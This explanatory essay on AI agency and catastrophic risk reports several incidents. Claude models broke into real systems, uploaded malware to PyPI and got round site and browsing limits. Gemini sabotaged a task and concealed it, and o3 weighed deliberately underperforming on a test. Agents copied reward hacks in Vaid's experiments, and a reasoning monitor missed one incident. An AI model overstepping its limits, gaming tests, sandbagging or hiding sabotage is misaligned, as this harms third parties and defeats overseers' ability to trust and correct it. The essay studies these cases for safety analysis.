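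Hägele and colleagues infer that failures of advanced AI are more likely to look like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their study is the best evidence here for plain incoherence, and it counts against picturing every failing model as a hidden paperclip maximiser. But nearly all their tasks had a definite right answer, and they believe the training objectives for these tasks were sound. They say bias could come to dominate where developers reward the wrong thing, which is the kind of case that worried Bostrom.

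A model can also behave inconsistently across runs but consistently within one. Gemini's secret sabotage occurred in 11 of 20 runs, yet in the run that Lynch and colleagues describe in detail, it made a plan, carried it out and concealed it. If an agent pursues a harmful plan in one run in a thousand, its average behaviour will look harmless, but over a million runs it will pursue a thousand harmful plans.

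Averaging several attempts can reduce variance. If the third assistant proposed four payments and the company paid their average, the variance of the payment would fall from 100 to 25 and the incoherence from 50% to 20%, while the bias would stay the same. Averaging works for proposed payments or exam answers, but it can't undo an action an agent has already taken, such as deleting a database.

### Persistence in the real world

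Anthropic's investigations in 2026 provide evidence from outside planned simulations. In September the company published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had to find a secret piece of information on a fictional target. Their instructions stated that they had no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the exercises and they had access.

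Claude Mythos 5 went furthest, uploading malicious software to PyPI, a public library from which programmers install code. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used a password or key leaked by one of them to get into a security company's database. The model repeatedly wrote that everything around it was a simulation. Anthropic had taken such statements largely at face value in July but withdrew that interpretation in September. When researchers replayed parts of the incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model mostly continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

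Anthropic attributes the incidents to biased reasoning and recklessness. It found no sign that the models had goals beyond the exercise or tried to hide what they had done. Claude Opus 4.7, for instance, recognised that it was attacking a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise because its name matched the fictional target's. In a later simulation, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. It is uncertain how well these rates apply outside the simulation.

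Models have also taken unintended actions in tasks such as filling in forms, which, unlike security exercises, do not ask them to attack anything. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes milder cases, some involving American government websites. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got round restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to evade the limits of its browsing tool. Anthropic says the known cases had minimal impact.

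Most of these were cases of what Anthropic calls persistence, according to PyTorchKR (2026), a Korean programmers' forum that summarised the report. When Claude couldn't finish a task as instructed, it worked around the restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic thinks clearer instructions might have prevented some of the failures, but ambiguous requests are common in real use. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

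These failures don't fit neatly under human-like motives or alien goals. A person under pressure to finish might also persuade himself that a rule didn't apply, and Mythos 5's reasoning reads much like that. But training that rewards finished tasks could produce the same behaviour without any feeling of pressure. The aim was small and came from people, but the disregard for everything outside it resembles the paperclip maximiser's. Anthropic had seen signs of this by April, when its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) assessed an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic did not believe that model had dangerous coherent goals, but had observed that it was willing to take misaligned actions to complete tasks.

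A collection of incidents can't show how often such incidents happen in ordinary use, and it is weak evidence about motives. Anthropic's researchers looked for the origin of the biased reasoning and found no single cause. The company was also investigating its own product, although it has agreed to let METR, the organisation that measures time horizons, examine the September cases independently.

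### Plans in plain English

In 2023, Goldstein and the philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argued that agents built from language models lower the risk of an existential catastrophe. The agents they meant combine a language model with a program that stores goals, memories and plans as ordinary sentences. An owner can read such an agent's plans. She can also give it instructions in English, instead of designing a points system that might reward unintended behaviour, such as steering a boat in circles.

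One objection is that developers now train the models inside these agents with reinforcement learning. The owner may give her instruction in English, but the model has already been trained with a points system and may have learned from it to finish tasks by almost any means. The October incidents are consistent with this. Claude understood what its users wanted but was too ready to break rules to do it.

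Another objection is that an agent's written reasoning may not show why it acts as it does. Anthropic tested monitoring software that reads this reasoning. The software would have caught the other incidents it was tried on, but it missed the one involving Mythos 5. The model had repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation, and the software also classified the situation as one. Readable plans are still an advantage of language models over AlphaZero, which produces nothing comparable. But a monitor needs to compare the plan with what the agent does. Anthropic found that its newer monitors, which can block an agent's actions as it works, reliably caught this kind of behaviour.

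### Rivals that resemble people

Salib and Goldstein think that if imitating humans gives future AIs broadly human motives, this would undermine the classic argument for catastrophe. As they describe it, that argument treats an AI's goal as a random draw from all possible goals. They find it hard to imagine a modern language model fetching paperclips and then consuming the world to recount them.

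They don't find this very comforting, because humans compete for scarce resources, and the results range from petty crime to world war. People and AIs would also have reasons to cooperate and reasons to fight, and much would depend on what each side expected the other to do.

An AI that prefers peace and has no wish to harm anyone can still attack if it thinks people are likely to attack it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that peaceful trade is worth 10 to each side. If one side attacks a peaceful opponent, the attacker gets 6 and the opponent gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 2. An AI that expects people to remain peaceful with probability *p* can expect 10*p* from trading and 6*p* + 2(1 − *p*) from attacking. Trading is better for the AI if *p* is more than one third, and attacking is better if *p* is less.

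Salib and Goldstein propose making peace more credible by giving sufficiently capable AIs the right to make contracts, own property and bring certain lawsuits. A paperclip maximiser would instead need its goal corrected, so it differs from a human-like rival in the remedy as well as the cause of the danger. The warning signs could be much the same, since either might gather money and resist shutdown.

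The remedy works only if victory is worth less to the AI than peace. If attacking a peaceful opponent were worth 12 instead of 6, the AI would do better to attack, no matter what it expected people to do. Bales and colleagues give one reason this could happen. Software is easy to copy, so capable AIs could become very numerous, and if they cooperated, their numbers alone might let them seize power. Property rights could make this easier by letting AIs buy computers to run more copies.

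Language models might be able to persuade people instead of fighting them. *Understanding Cognition-Induced Risks in Agentic AI Systems* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of more than 1,800 people in which conversations with language models substantially changed opinions on public events and voting decisions. Language models learn how people talk at the start of their training, whereas a paperclip maximiser would have to work out how to persuade people.

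## Catastrophes that no system aims at

An AI that competes with people for resources has a goal, whether or not it is human-like. Large-scale harm can also happen when none of the systems involved has a harmful goal. Someone might misuse a tool that works correctly, several programs that are harmless on their own might interact in harmful ways, or damage might build up over decades without any single decision causing it.

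### A tool in the wrong hands

Drug-design software searches for molecules that might work as medicines. In 2022, researchers at the American company Collaborations Pharmaceuticals tested what would happen if someone used such a model to look for poisons. The model normally penalized toxicity, and the researchers made it reward toxicity instead. The same search then proposed many molecules that the model predicted would be highly toxic, some of them similar to a known nerve agent.

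In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) describes the study as a wake-up call and says that combining machine learning with specialist knowledge of chemistry or toxicology can substantially lower the technical barriers to making such weapons. But the researchers already had that knowledge, and they produced only a list of molecules. Someone would still have to make the substance and spread it without dying or getting caught.

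AI tools for designing living things matter more for the risk of a global catastrophe than tools for designing nerve agents, which can kill many people in one place but can't copy themselves as pathogens do. In March 2025, the US National Academies judged that AI tools could design simple structures such as toxins but not a new virus. Later that year, researchers used AI to write complete genomes for working viruses, though these infect only bacteria. Judgements about what the tools can do therefore go out of date quickly. The danger also depends on who can download a tool, what its developers left out of the training data, and whether companies that make DNA to order check what they are making.

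None of these safeguards involves looking for bad motives in the machine, because the danger comes from its users, as with Karnofsky's ideal tool.

### Twenty minutes in May

In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. Staff at two regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), spent months working out what had happened. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reproduces an edited version of their summary.

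Investors were already nervous that day about the debt crisis in Europe. The trouble began with the E-Mini, a contract whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. By 2:30 p.m., offers to buy E-Minis had fallen from nearly $6 billion to $2.65 billion, so a big sale would move the price more than usual.

At 2:32, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. Its program was set to sell at a rate equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. For an earlier sale of similar size, the company had combined manual trading with programs that took account of price and time. The first 75,000 contracts in that sale took more than five hours to sell, compared with 20 minutes for all 75,000 this time.

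The 9% rule makes sense if heavy trading means plenty of buyers. But many of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, whose programs avoid holding much at once and soon began selling what they had bought. Suppose 10,000 contracts change hands in one minute, so the fund's program sells 900 in the next. If traders then pass the same contracts back and forth until 40,000 change hands in a minute, the program will sell 3,600, even though there are no new buyers.

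Something like this happened on 6 May. The E-Mini fell by about 3% in the four minutes before 2:45. Then, in about 14 seconds, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts, but their holdings grew by only about 200. The price dropped another 1.7%, and offers to buy fell to less than 1% of their level that morning.

At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. Selling eased, buyers returned, and the price steadied, then began to rise. The fund's program kept selling as the price rose, until about 2:51.

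A second crisis followed in individual shares. Many firms' trading systems had paused automatically when prices fell so sharply, leaving staff to decide whether to continue. Gregg Berman (2010), in *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash*, reports that firms told him and his colleagues at the SEC they couldn't tell whether the prices were real or a data error, and that many decided to trade less or stop. Some orders then met placeholder quotes that nobody had expected to use, and shares traded for as little as a penny or as much as $100,000. Procter & Gamble, a large maker of household goods, was down 23% one minute and 36% the next. Berman was surprised that nobody had stepped in to buy it when it was down 23%.

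The regulators' report focused on the fund's sale, but CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton said in his statement *Crash Cart* (2010) that there was "no one culprit". *The Flash Crash*, a study of detailed trading records, found that high-frequency traders had behaved as they had on the previous three days, and concluded that they did not cause the crash. Testing their programs on an ordinary day would therefore have revealed nothing unusual. The danger came from how the programs behaved together when buyers were scarce.

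### Why the market recovered

Most prices were back to normal by 3:00. The exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level. Investors could work out roughly what the shares were worth because the companies still had the same factories and customers as they had that morning, and the short pause gave people with money time to buy.

Human judgement was partly a safeguard, but it also contributed to the second crisis, which happened because so many cautious people withdrew at about the same time. Berman compares the market to a stadium, where everyone can see if they all sit or all stand, but not if half sit and half stand. Regulators therefore introduced a shared rule that paused trading in a share for five minutes if its price had moved 10% in the previous five.

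A military version of the crash might not be recoverable, because a missile strike can't be cancelled afterward the way trades can. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch (2021) imagines two countries that monitor each other's weapons with AI and retaliate automatically against any attack. One system malfunctions and starts a war that kills everyone. In a second version, people make the final decision, but they have public orders to retaliate, so a false alarm has the same result.

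More reliable detectors would make this war less likely, but Critch points out that the policy of answering threats with threats is also part of the cause. He links this to what the researchers Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe call structural risk, which arises from interactions among many people, organisations and systems rather than from a single misuse or malfunction.

The flash crash is good evidence that programs can cause serious disruption without any of them aiming at it. It is limited as evidence about AI because the programs were simple, a person chose to start the big sale, and the damage was mostly temporary. It also provides little evidence about how likely such disruption is in fields where activity can't be paused.

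### Small harms that add up

Kasirzadeh contrasts two hypotheses about existential risk from AI. Under the decisive hypothesis, the catastrophe is an abrupt event, such as a superintelligence taking control. Under the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

A hypothetical city shows why the weakening matters. It has five independent ways of coping with a blackout, such as hospital generators and a spare phone network, and each fails in 10% of blackouts. All five fail together in one blackout in 100,000. If years of neglect raise each failure rate to 50%, all five will fail together in one blackout in 32, even though the blackouts are no worse than before. None of the five changes would look like the start of a catastrophe.

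Kasirzadeh illustrates her hypothesis with a scenario set in 2040. AI has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and forged videos and personalised propaganda have destroyed much of people's trust in what they read and see. Governments watch their citizens constantly, while household devices have given criminals new ways to break into important networks. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off power on three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, and governments are too busy with crises at home to organise a joint response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

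The attack in this story is deliberate, but Kasirzadeh argues that a healthier society would have survived it, so preventing the next attack is only part of the remedy. She would keep central, international oversight of the most advanced AI and add a network of bodies that monitor particular sectors and share data, much as financial regulators look for weaknesses across the banking system.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, and gives the example of COVID-19, which began in one region and soon disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic shows how quickly trouble can spread, but it is weak evidence that a collapse would be permanent, because the world recovered from much of the disruption.

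Kasirzadeh also answers the objection that nobody could track so many interacting harms. She says the complexity is realistic and calls for better monitoring and computer simulations. That is a reasonable research plan, but the hypothesis is hard to test for now, because almost any bad news about AI could count as another step towards collapse and nobody has established where the critical thresholds are. She lists the search for early warning signs among the open questions.

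### Institutions that stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slow catastrophe that doesn't need a final shock. It starts from the observation that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well, though far from perfectly. This is partly because people make deliberate choices, such as how to vote and what to buy. It is also because these institutions depend on human work, which gives them a reason to keep people alive, educated and reasonably content.

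When a woman buys a coffee, farmers, drivers and baristas have supplied it because they want to be paid, and she can pay because she does useful work. In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to workers for over a century, and consumer spending is around 70% of the economy. If AI did her job and theirs more cheaply, her employer would have no reason to pay her, and the economy could keep growing without providing her with coffee.

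States have similarly depended on citizens to pay taxes and serve in armies, which gave governments reasons to build schools and extend the vote. A government funded mainly by taxes on AI companies would have less to lose by ignoring its citizens. Harmful ideologies have also had a natural limit, because one that destroys its followers tends to disappear with them. That limit would not apply to an ideology that AI systems could spread among themselves.

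Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. Suppose an economy produces $100 and people receive $60 of it. If their income doubles to $120 while total output grows to $10,000, they are twice as rich but relatively disempowered, because their share has fallen from 60% to 1.2%. The disempowerment becomes absolute if AI-run businesses bid up the price of land and energy until people can't afford food and heating.

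The early signs could be reassuring. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise at first as AI takes over more tasks, then collapse before it has taken over all of them. People may also stop training for jobs they expect AI to do, which would make employers even more dependent on AI.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could struggle to stop this process even if they noticed it, because AI companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion, and the institutions that people might use to protect themselves would also be weakening. Petr Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, finds this sort of story implausible. He says that both Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh describe feedback that makes matters worse but leave out feedback that slows things down, such as organised resistance. He borrows the historian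 Alex Roland's metaphor that a technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it.

Jedlička is right that neither account gives resistance much of a role, though Kulveit and colleagues explain why they expect it to fail. His objection offers little comfort. He expects major social conflict over AI, perhaps before the most advanced systems exist, because people act on what they believe is coming. Similarly, a rumour that a bank will fail can make it fail if enough customers withdraw their money.

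Another objection is that people can keep their influence without working. Retired people do little paid work, yet democratic governments spend a great deal on them because they vote. This suggests that deliberate control can survive some loss of economic usefulness. But retired people live among workers who expect to retire one day, and no country has run an economy that needs hardly anyone's work. Kulveit and colleagues also accept that people might live off investments or government payments. Those arrangements would have to survive any political change for as long as AI did the work.

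The remedies would differ from those for a power-seeking agent. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), which treats gradual loss of control as unintentional, says much of the work would involve managing how society adopts AI and making sure people's needs are met. Kulveit and colleagues say making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing the whole process.

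### A production process with nobody in charge

Critch tells a more detailed story of how obedient systems could lead to disaster. Companies adopt software that helps managers make decisions, then let it manage staff directly. Companies that keep people in charge fall behind. The most automated companies increasingly trade with one another and build their own factories, until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside. They sell people excellent goods at very low prices, so regulators struggle to show that anyone has been harmed. By the time people realise that the companies' aims conflict with human survival, they depend on the companies to stay alive. The companies eventually use up or destroy resources that people need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water.

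Critch then changes the details, but the ending stays the same because competition rewards whoever automates next. In one version, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate and governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the companies and grow faster.

Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, one that tends to reach the same result whoever carries out each step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and she catches up. It may be easier to persuade the whole group to eat somewhere else than to persuade her alone. Likewise, shutting down one company might achieve little if a competitor took its place. Critch doesn't think it helps to treat the process itself as an agent. Drexler similarly warned against inferring that an economy has a will from the way it drifts.

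Readers of the story objected that the companies' AI systems are simply misaligned, as in older stories about a single rogue AI. They argued that an automated chief executive that really served its shareholders would warn the board that the company was heading for disaster. Critch replied that the board might already have told it to stop asking for guidance, because weekly meetings were slowing the company down. Every board might wish that the others would slow down too.

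An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Two companies each earn 10 if both boards meet their AI every week. If only one board drops the meetings, its company earns 12 and the other earns 4. If both drop them, each earns 6. Each company earns more by dropping the meetings, whatever its rival does, so both drop them and earn 6 instead of 10, even though the AI systems have followed their instructions throughout.

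A fine of 3 for dropping the meetings would make each company better off keeping them. This fits Critch's view that researchers should work on how companies and countries reach agreements, as well as on making each system obey. But a fine in one country won't help much if the companies can move to another, as they do in his third version.

The critics also doubted that competition would be so harsh. Keeping humanity alive might take only a tiny fraction of an advanced economy's resources, which owners could set aside without falling far behind. Critch agreed that this fraction would be small in the long run, but he thought that ignoring human values could give a company a decisive advantage early on. His story depends heavily on this point but can't show whether it is true. It is much clearer that obedient systems can produce a result none of their owners wants, as the example of the meetings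 shows.

### Agents that copy a cheat

Researchers can test some effects of groups directly. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments, with 20,111 agents in total, on whether AI agents learn to cheat from one another. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct program would fail. The instructions forbade agents to alter the tests or write code aimed at particular test inputs, and told them to report any task they couldn't complete. An agent counted as cheating if it got past the faulty test anyway, for example by making its program return the wrong answer the test expected.

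Most of the agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. When they worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 with a shared record of each member's code, which a computer labelled "accepted" if it passed the tests. In the first round, when the record was empty, 33% cheated. Among agents that later saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

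Those last two figures might exaggerate the effect of seeing a cheat, because some problems may be easier to cheat on, and those would produce both more cheats and more imitators. In other experiments, Vaid controlled what the record contained. These are the shares of agents that cheated in those experiments.

| Model | No accepted cheat in the record | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
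| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

The effect is still large, but 44% of Luna agents in teams cheated without seeing any cheating, compared with 7% of those working alone. Vaid traced most of this difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When single agents read that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. Part of the apparent group behaviour therefore came from the wording of the instructions rather than from being in a group.

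Many agents copied the cheat even after it was rejected. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them in the record also cheated. The experiments support two explanations. Agents may treat an accepted cheat as permission, and they may also learn from the record, even from a rejected cheat, how to pass a test that every honest program fails.

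The cheating also carried over to new work. On a second problem in the same conversation, with an empty record, 70% of agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%, so most of the effect disappeared without the earlier conversation.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the code of six neighbours. Each network had one planted agent that always cheated and 64 that were always honest. Nothing was labelled as accepted. On the first problem, the share of cheats rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when the honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12% when they posted warnings. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the others 2%. But on the second problem, none of the 3,055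 agents cheated, so the spread depended on the task as well as the network.

Timing mattered for warnings in the smaller teams too. After an honest agent's warning, 20% of agents cheated if the record hadn't labelled the cheat, but 82% did if the record had already labelled it as accepted. Vaid therefore suggests accepting work only after it passes hidden tests, and making sure warnings reach the team first.

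Claude Opus 5.5 was an exception, reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid notes that in a different study, an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so the ranking of models may depend on the setting. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, so the results don't measure how often a company's real agents start cheating on their own. They do show that how an agent behaves alone can be a very poor guide to how it will behave in a team.

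### The behaviour of the whole

*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025), a paper from IBM Research, argues that researchers focus too much on what individual models can do. It proposes applying systems theory, which studies how the behaviour of a whole arises from its interacting parts, to groups of AI agents together with their users and environment.

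Under one definition, a system has "functional agency" if it chooses actions that serve an objective, represents how actions lead to outcomes, and adapts when that relationship changes. An ordinary thermostat doesn't qualify because it follows a fixed rule. But a building could qualify if it had a hundred thermostats and a program that recorded which ones kept their rooms comfortable, then copied their settings to the others. If the owner replaced the windows, better settings would spread through the building. The building would have adapted even though no single thermostat had, and the program's records would serve as a crude model of what works.

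Miehling and colleagues expect much more impressive abilities to emerge from groups of language models, including better reasoning about causes. This would be a problem for attempts to keep AI safe by using only weak or narrow agents, since a group of them might be neither weak nor narrow. Drexler had the same worry about connected services. Vaid's experiments support the case for testing groups, but they show a bad habit spreading rather than a group becoming more capable than its members. Miehling and colleagues don't claim that a systems theory would immediately solve any of these problems.

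### Whether AI is incidental

Someone could accept all of this and still say that these are old human problems, since poisoners, market panics and companies that cut corners all existed before AI. Thomas Krendl Gilbert (tkgilbert online), who contributed to Critch's idea, explains such processes by the structure of a market, including its monopolies, regulators and unions, which economists and sociologists already study. Vaid likewise compares the cheating agents to people, who break rules more readily when they see others get away with it.

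One way to test the objection is to replace the machines with people and ask whether the harm would still happen. For the drug-design study, the answer is mixed. Skilled chemists could look for poisons without AI, but more slowly, and the worry is that software will let less skilled people do it. In the flash crash, human traders could have panicked, as they often had before, but they couldn't have passed 27,000 contracts back and forth in 14 seconds. In the second version of Critch's accidental war, people rather than AI make the final decision, and the outcome is the same.

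The objection is weakest against gradual disempowerment. Companies have always had reasons to replace expensive workers, and weavers lost their jobs to machines long ago, but companies and the states that taxed them still needed people for other work. Kulveit and colleagues' argument would fail at its first step if companies could hire only people, because each replacement would also have wages to spend and a vote.

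## How these systems are assessed and classified

Regulators and AI companies have to make decisions about AI systems without first settling whether those systems are agents. Most of their assessments start with what a system can do. Some also consider what it tends to do, and hardly any consider whether it is like a mind. This approach works much better for some dangers than for others.

### Capabilities, tendencies and settings

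The European Union's AI Act places special duties on companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) describes one way for these companies to show that they are meeting their safety duties. According to the European Commission, its safety chapter is relevant to only a small number of providers.

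Companies that sign the code agree to look for sources of risk of three kinds.

| Source of risk | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | What the model can do | Evading human oversight |
| Propensities | What it tends to do | Resisting changes to its goals |
| Affordances and context | What its situation allows | Access to critical infrastructure |

The code lists 14 capabilities, 10 propensities, and 13 affordances and other circumstances, such as the number of users and how easily someone could steal the model. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes that providers must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, providers write scenarios, test the model, estimate the danger and keep monitoring after release. If the risk is unacceptable, they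 add safeguards and assess it again.

None of the lists includes being mind-like, though the list of propensities includes pursuing goals and seeking power. Capability also determines which models the safety chapter covers, because the Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The chapter's duties might therefore not apply to a less capable model, even if its propensities were much worse.

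The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, uses a similar division to explain how people might lose control of AI. A system would need the ability to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability harmfully, and a setting that gave it the opportunity. The setting includes how critical the system's work is, what it can access and what it has permission to do. For example, a model with access to cloud computers has opportunities to copy itself that a customer-service chatbot lacks.

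Bengio and colleagues define the relevant capabilities only by a system's outputs and their effects. Deception, for instance, means systematically producing false beliefs in others. In one experiment, a game-playing AI explained its silence by telling another player it was on the phone with its girlfriend. Such behaviour can count as deception even if nothing in the program resembles an intention to lie. Defining capabilities this way makes testing easier, but two systems can give the same false answer for different reasons, and the reason may determine what each does next.

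Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) relies even more on capabilities. Google works out how a model could cause severe harm, then identifies the smallest set of capabilities the model would need to do so. If a model reaches none of the company's thresholds, Google considers its risk acceptable. It takes tendencies into account only for some of the models that reach a threshold. In April 2026, Google introduced a lower threshold. A model reaches it by being good enough at understanding its situation and avoiding basic oversight that Google can't rule out the model significantly undermining human control. Google can still accept the risk from such a model if it judges that the model is very unlikely to have harmful tendencies.

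Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) comes closer to describing an agent. One of its thresholds applies to systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a moderate capacity for "autonomous, goal-directed operation and subterfuge". The concern is that such a system could carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely, whether someone gave it that aim deliberately or by accident.

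*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of 12 developers and finds that most set capability thresholds. The European approach also matters outside Europe. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a framework explaining how its practices fit the EU code and a Californian law.

### Why capabilities come first

One reason to start with capabilities is that a single success can show that a model is able to do something. A tendency is a rate, so it takes many trials to show that a model rarely does harm. If a model sabotages a share *r* of its tasks, the probability of seeing no sabotage in *n* independent tests is

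(1 − *r*)<sup>*n*</sup>

Suppose a model sabotages one task in 10,000. An evaluator who runs 1,000 tests has about a 90% chance of seeing no sabotage. She would need about 30,000 tests without any sabotage to be 95% confident that the rate was below one in 10,000.

It is harder to show that a model can't do something than to show that it can. A failed test may only mean that the evaluator gave the model poor instructions or too little computing power. Google therefore tries to test models with the additional software and computing power that people are likely to use with them. Results also go out of date. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that long-term autonomous operation was not yet feasible. By November, public models were completing some day-long software tasks in METR's tests.

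A more serious problem arises if a system can respond to being tested. Bengio and colleagues describe experiments in which models did worse than usual on capability tests when given information that high scores would lead to restrictions. In one test, OpenAI's o3 wrote in its reasoning that it might be facing an alignment test, and it discussed deliberately doing badly so that the company would deploy it.

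Engineers can test what a bridge or a route planner can do without considering motives, because neither can deliberately underperform. But if a system recognises tests and tends to hide its abilities, the result of a capability test depends on that tendency, so evaluators can't safely put off assessing tendencies. Google's threshold for stealth partly addresses this by treating the ability to hide as a capability to watch for. However, a model that was good enough at hiding might conceal that ability too.

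*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists system evaluations and the assessment of loss-of-control risk as separate research topics. This division seems sensible if assessing loss-of-control risk has to allow for systems that try to mislead their testers.

### Three cases

The same questions about capabilities, tendencies and settings lead to very different tests for different systems.

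| System | What can it do? | What does it tend to do? | What does its setting allow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological design tool | Design a dangerous virus? | Little to measure | Who can download it? |
| Question-answering model | Help a novice make one? | Mislead its users? | Who acts on the answers? |
| Network of services | Do more together than separately? | Repeat one another's errors? | What does it control, and who can stop it? |

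#### A biological design tool

The EU code wouldn't directly cover a specialised design tool, because it applies to general-purpose models. Google likewise limits its framework to models that show "significant generality". A narrow tool could fall outside both, even if it were better at designing viruses than any model they cover. The EU code would still apply to the tool indirectly if a company connected a covered chatbot to it, because the code's list of model affordances includes access to other AI models.

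Bengio and colleagues do discuss biological tools, and the figures they report suggest that this gap matters. One study found that 23% of the highest-performing tools had high potential for misuse, and that 61.5% of those were fully open source. About one in seven of the highest-performing tools therefore had high potential for misuse and was fully open source. In another study, only 3% of 375 tools had any safeguards.

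Testing the tool's tendencies would reveal little because the motive comes from the user, as it did in the study that used drug-design software to search for poisons.

Testing a biological design tool's capabilities is useful but difficult. Building a dangerous virus to see whether the design works could break the law or an international treaty, so researchers often use harmless substitute tasks, such as growing low-risk bacteria. Most tests also examine only one tool at a time. An attacker might use a chatbot to operate the design tool, then ask it for help when a laboratory procedure fails. Testing the chatbot and the design tool separately could underestimate what an attacker could do with both.

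#### A question-answering model

The EU code covers leading general-purpose models even if they only answer questions, and Google's framework covers its own leading models. Tests for dangerous knowledge are among the most developed. In one test, o3 outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology procedures.

A model that answers test questions correctly may not help anyone make a weapon, so researchers run uplift studies, which compare people who have an AI model with people who have only the internet. Early studies found little or no effect, but their samples were small and the models soon became outdated. A more recent study found that models without safeguards helped substantially with tasks that stand in for the steps needed to obtain a bioweapon. In 2025, several companies added safeguards because they couldn't rule out that their new models would help novices develop such weapons.

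These tests would miss a model that gives ordinary users persuasive but bad advice. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment in which training on human feedback made AI systems better at convincing people that their answers were correct, but no better at giving correct answers. A user satisfaction survey would have overrated these systems. Evaluators can detect this problem with questions that have known answers, but they have no known answers against which to check a plan to remake the world economy.

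A model that is safe as an adviser may become dangerous when a customer connects it to a bank account. Samwald and colleagues expect providers to consider software that customers might reasonably add, as far as providers can foresee it. This is sensible, but a company with millions of customers can't foresee everything they will build.

#### A network whose parts all pass

Suppose a water company uses 20 AI services, one after another, to decide how much of each chemical to add to the supply. Each service passes its own test by being right 99% of the time. If errors are independent and no later service corrects them, the whole chain will be right only about 82% of the time (0.99<sup>20</sup>).

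The company then adds three services to check the result, each of which misses 10% of faults. If they miss faults independently, all three will miss only one fault in 1,000. But if all three rely on the same underlying model and miss the same faults, they will all miss one in ten. Each service would get the same score on its own test in either case, so the company can't tell from those scores which kind of network it has.

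Bengio and colleagues describe both problems but say evidence from networks in real use is limited. Vaid's experiments give further reason for caution, since agents that rarely cheated when alone usually cheated after seeing a cheat that had been accepted.

Samwald and colleagues include collusion, poor coordination and interactions with other AI systems among their sources of risk. But the safety chapter places duties on model providers, and a provider may not know that a water company has connected its model to several others. The water company is in the best position to test the whole network, for example by feeding in false sensor readings and counting how many dangerous instructions get through, but the chapter doesn't apply to it.

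Even a good test of the whole network could miss a slower harm. Bengio and colleagues distinguish active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine human control, from passive loss of control, in which people come to rely on AI too much. The water network might work perfectly for 30 years while the company stopped training people to run the plant by hand. When the last engineer who could do so retired, the network's capabilities would be unchanged, so testing them would not reveal the loss.

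### What the taxonomies sort on

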